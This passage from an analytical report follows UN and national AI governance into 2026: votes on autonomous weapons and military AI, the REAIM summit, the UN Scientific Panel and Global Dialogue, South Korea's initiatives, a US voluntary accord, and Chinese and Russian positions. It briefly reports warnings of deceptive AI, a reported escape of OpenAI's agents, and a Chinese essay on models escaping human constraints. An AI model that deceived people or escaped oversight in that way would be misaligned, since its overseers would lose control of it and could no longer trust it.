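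This second request makes the resolution broader than Guterres's demand to the Council, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wider scope may have put off governments that accept the principle of human control. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both accepted that principle in 2024, and the US vote against the resolution a year later doesn't prove that Washington has abandoned it. Many of the 44 abstentions probably came from allies of nuclear powers, who rarely support Assembly texts that criticise how those powers run their arsenals.

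The votes show how much support depends on the subject.

| Subject of the resolution | Body and date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI | First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
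| Governance of civilian AI | Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

### The REAIM summit of 2026

Outside the UN, the REAIM summits that South Korea and the Netherlands had started were losing support. The third was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. RSIS counted 40 endorsements of its outcome, a third fewer than the 61 in Seoul. Britain, France, South Korea and Ukraine were among those endorsing it. China did not endorse it, as it had not in Seoul, and neither did the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint.

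The 40 endorsements in A Coruña are not directly comparable with the 166 votes for the Assembly's resolution. Governments are slower to associate themselves with principles for their own armed forces, as the endorsements did, than to vote for further discussion. The decline from Seoul is more telling because it compares endorsements with endorsements. It also weakens the case for South Korea's approach. Voluntary principles were supposed to be acceptable to big military powers that would not accept a treaty, but by 2026 neither of the two largest would accept them.

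### The Scientific Panel

In his speech to the Council, Guterres pointed governments to two new bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly had created both on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel's yearly report should be relevant to policy but should not prescribe which policies governments choose.

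The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members are scientists appointed to write a report, and the Panel has no power over any country or company. The vote therefore suggests that the American objection extends beyond the centralised control that Kratsios had rejected in the Council five months earlier.

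The Panel published its preliminary report in July, accompanied by Bengio's warning about deceptive AI, and by September it had also described the escape of OpenAI's agents. This reporting is useful to the Council, whose members otherwise depend on whichever experts its president invites.

The Panel's usefulness is limited because the Assembly confined it to non-military AI. *The artificial intelligence we want*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, nonetheless presents the Panel as an early warning system for threats that include AI in autonomous weapons. The Panel can study a model that finds weaknesses in software, which an army might well use, but it has no mandate to examine how armies use it. Sierra Leone had complained to the Council that there was little hard data on AI in conflicts, and the Panel will not collect that data.

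### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to govern civilian AI. Guterres launched it in New York on 25 September 2025, the day after he addressed the Council. Its first full meeting was set for Geneva in July 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance takes focus at UN security dialogue*, and the second is due in New York in 2027. The chairs sum up the discussion, and nobody has to sign anything. Algeria had expressed hope for the Dialogue in the Council's debate. It may be the only regular chance for countries without leading AI companies to question the governments of countries that have them.

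Guterres presented the Dialogue and the Panel as two parts of a strategy whose third part was a global fund to build AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. The fund would address the unequal access that Lee and the African members had described. In November 2026 Zambia complained that developing countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

Zambia was explaining why it abstained on a Russian draft resolution about the governance of civilian AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reports 42 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the draft. The full Assembly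 was due to consider it in December and will probably adopt it, since the same governments sit there.

The text is mild. It affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, supports the Panel and the Dialogue, and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Western states were never likely to vote for a draft with these sponsors, but the stated objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also called their objections mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

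Kommersant reported a different account from Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, who said that Western countries had tried to stop the resolution and that its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations. Cuba similarly said that developing countries needed a say in the rules. Mexico voted for the draft but asked that the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue be respected.

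In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI and then a Chinese one, both without a vote. That consensus had been the best argument for leaving AI to the Assembly, but by November 2026 it had ended, even on civilian AI.

### South Korea after the debate

Lee kept his one definite promise to the Council, which concerned APEC. The AI Initiative that APEC leaders adopted in Gyeongju covers 2026 to 2030 and encourages members to cooperate on innovation, training and infrastructure. Like other APEC commitments, it is voluntary.

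Winning American and Chinese support for the same text on AI was still an achievement when the United States was voting against most UN texts on the subject. Both countries probably supported the initiative because it dealt with growth and investment and did not cover military uses. It fits Lee's formula of competing for national interest while cooperating for humankind, but only on the issues where those aims conflict least.

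Lee's later speeches kept to the subject of sharing AI's benefits. In June 2026 he attended the G7 summit in Evian, France, as one of five invited leaders, and stressed the "utmost importance" of sharing those benefits with all countries, according to *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (Audouin, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The session was about development aid, which many donors had been cutting, and the heads of the World Bank and the African Development Bank were there, so access to AI was a sensible topic to raise.

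At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Lee presented a "K-Initiative". *Lee vows efforts to help swiftly resume US-N. Korea dialogue* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he promised to lead efforts to turn AI into a tool against climate change, disease, hunger and displacement, and to work to give every country and individual access to AI. He also warned that AI could deepen inequality and mentioned low youth employment. According to the newspaper, the role he wanted for the Security Council was to help sustain dialogue with North Korea. France's Council briefing on the most advanced AI models was scheduled for the next day.

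Within a year, Lee had largely replaced his image of AI as a tiger with that of a "silicon curtain" between those with access to AI and those without. He had good reasons to do so. South Korea had lost its seat on the Council, the REAIM summits were shrinking, and South Korea has something to offer on unequal access because it has chip factories, AI companies and experience of being poor. But the change also meant that he was no longer pressing the Council to "seek new collective responses" to AI, as he had at the debate.

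South Korea's UN mission and the UN's counter-terrorism office organised an event for 12 February 2026 on AI and violent extremism, at which the UN planned to launch its first practice guide on the subject. During the debate, Portugal had asked for practical guides for peacekeeping. A guide has no legal force, but it may be more useful than a declaration to an official deciding whether to buy software marketed as able to spot extremists.

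### What the great powers accepted

The United States has changed its policy at home more than abroad. On 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios warned the Council against drifting towards global governance, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

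Panama had asked the Council for independent audits of AI systems, and these companies build some of the systems it meant. If the auditors get proper access, the accord could do more for safety than most of the speeches in the debate. But Panama wanted public scrutiny under an international framework. Under the accord, the companies have made promises to the US government, which could release them at any time, and no other government is involved. Kratsios could therefore sincerely support the accord and still vote against everything in the table above.

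China's position at the UN has barely moved. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved China's fourth resolution since 2021 on the peaceful use of technology. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, quotes the foreign ministry as saying that the resolution calls for a stronger UN role and urges states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations. Ma Zhaoxu made the same complaint in the debate when he objected to "high fences". The resolution would help China buy advanced chips and would place no new requirements on the Chinese army.

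Chinese officials have become more worried about the technology itself. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that a runaway increase in their abilities could threaten human survival. The essay isn't policy, but officials across China read the journal for signs of what the leadership thinks. In 2025 Ma had mostly talked to the Council about terrorists, arms races and unfair restrictions.

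Russia has moved from objecting to making proposals, at least on civilian AI. Its Second Committee draft was the kind of text Polyanskiy had asked for, negotiated in a body where every state has a vote. On military AI, Russia opposed the Assembly's resolution and obstructed the Geneva conference, both in forums open to far more states than the Council. In 2025 it had complained that Western countries were over-represented on the Council, but that complaint can't explain its conduct in forums where about a hundred countries, most of them outside the West, wanted binding rules.

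The campaign for red lines that Bengio supports wanted an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026, and governments have not produced one. The American accord and the planned Chinese standards might eventually forbid some of the same things. Neither would give the other country's government a way to verify compliance, which was Bengio's condition for agreements between rivals that don't trust each other. An auditor hired by OpenAI reports to OpenAI and perhaps to Washington, and Beijing has no reason to trust the result.
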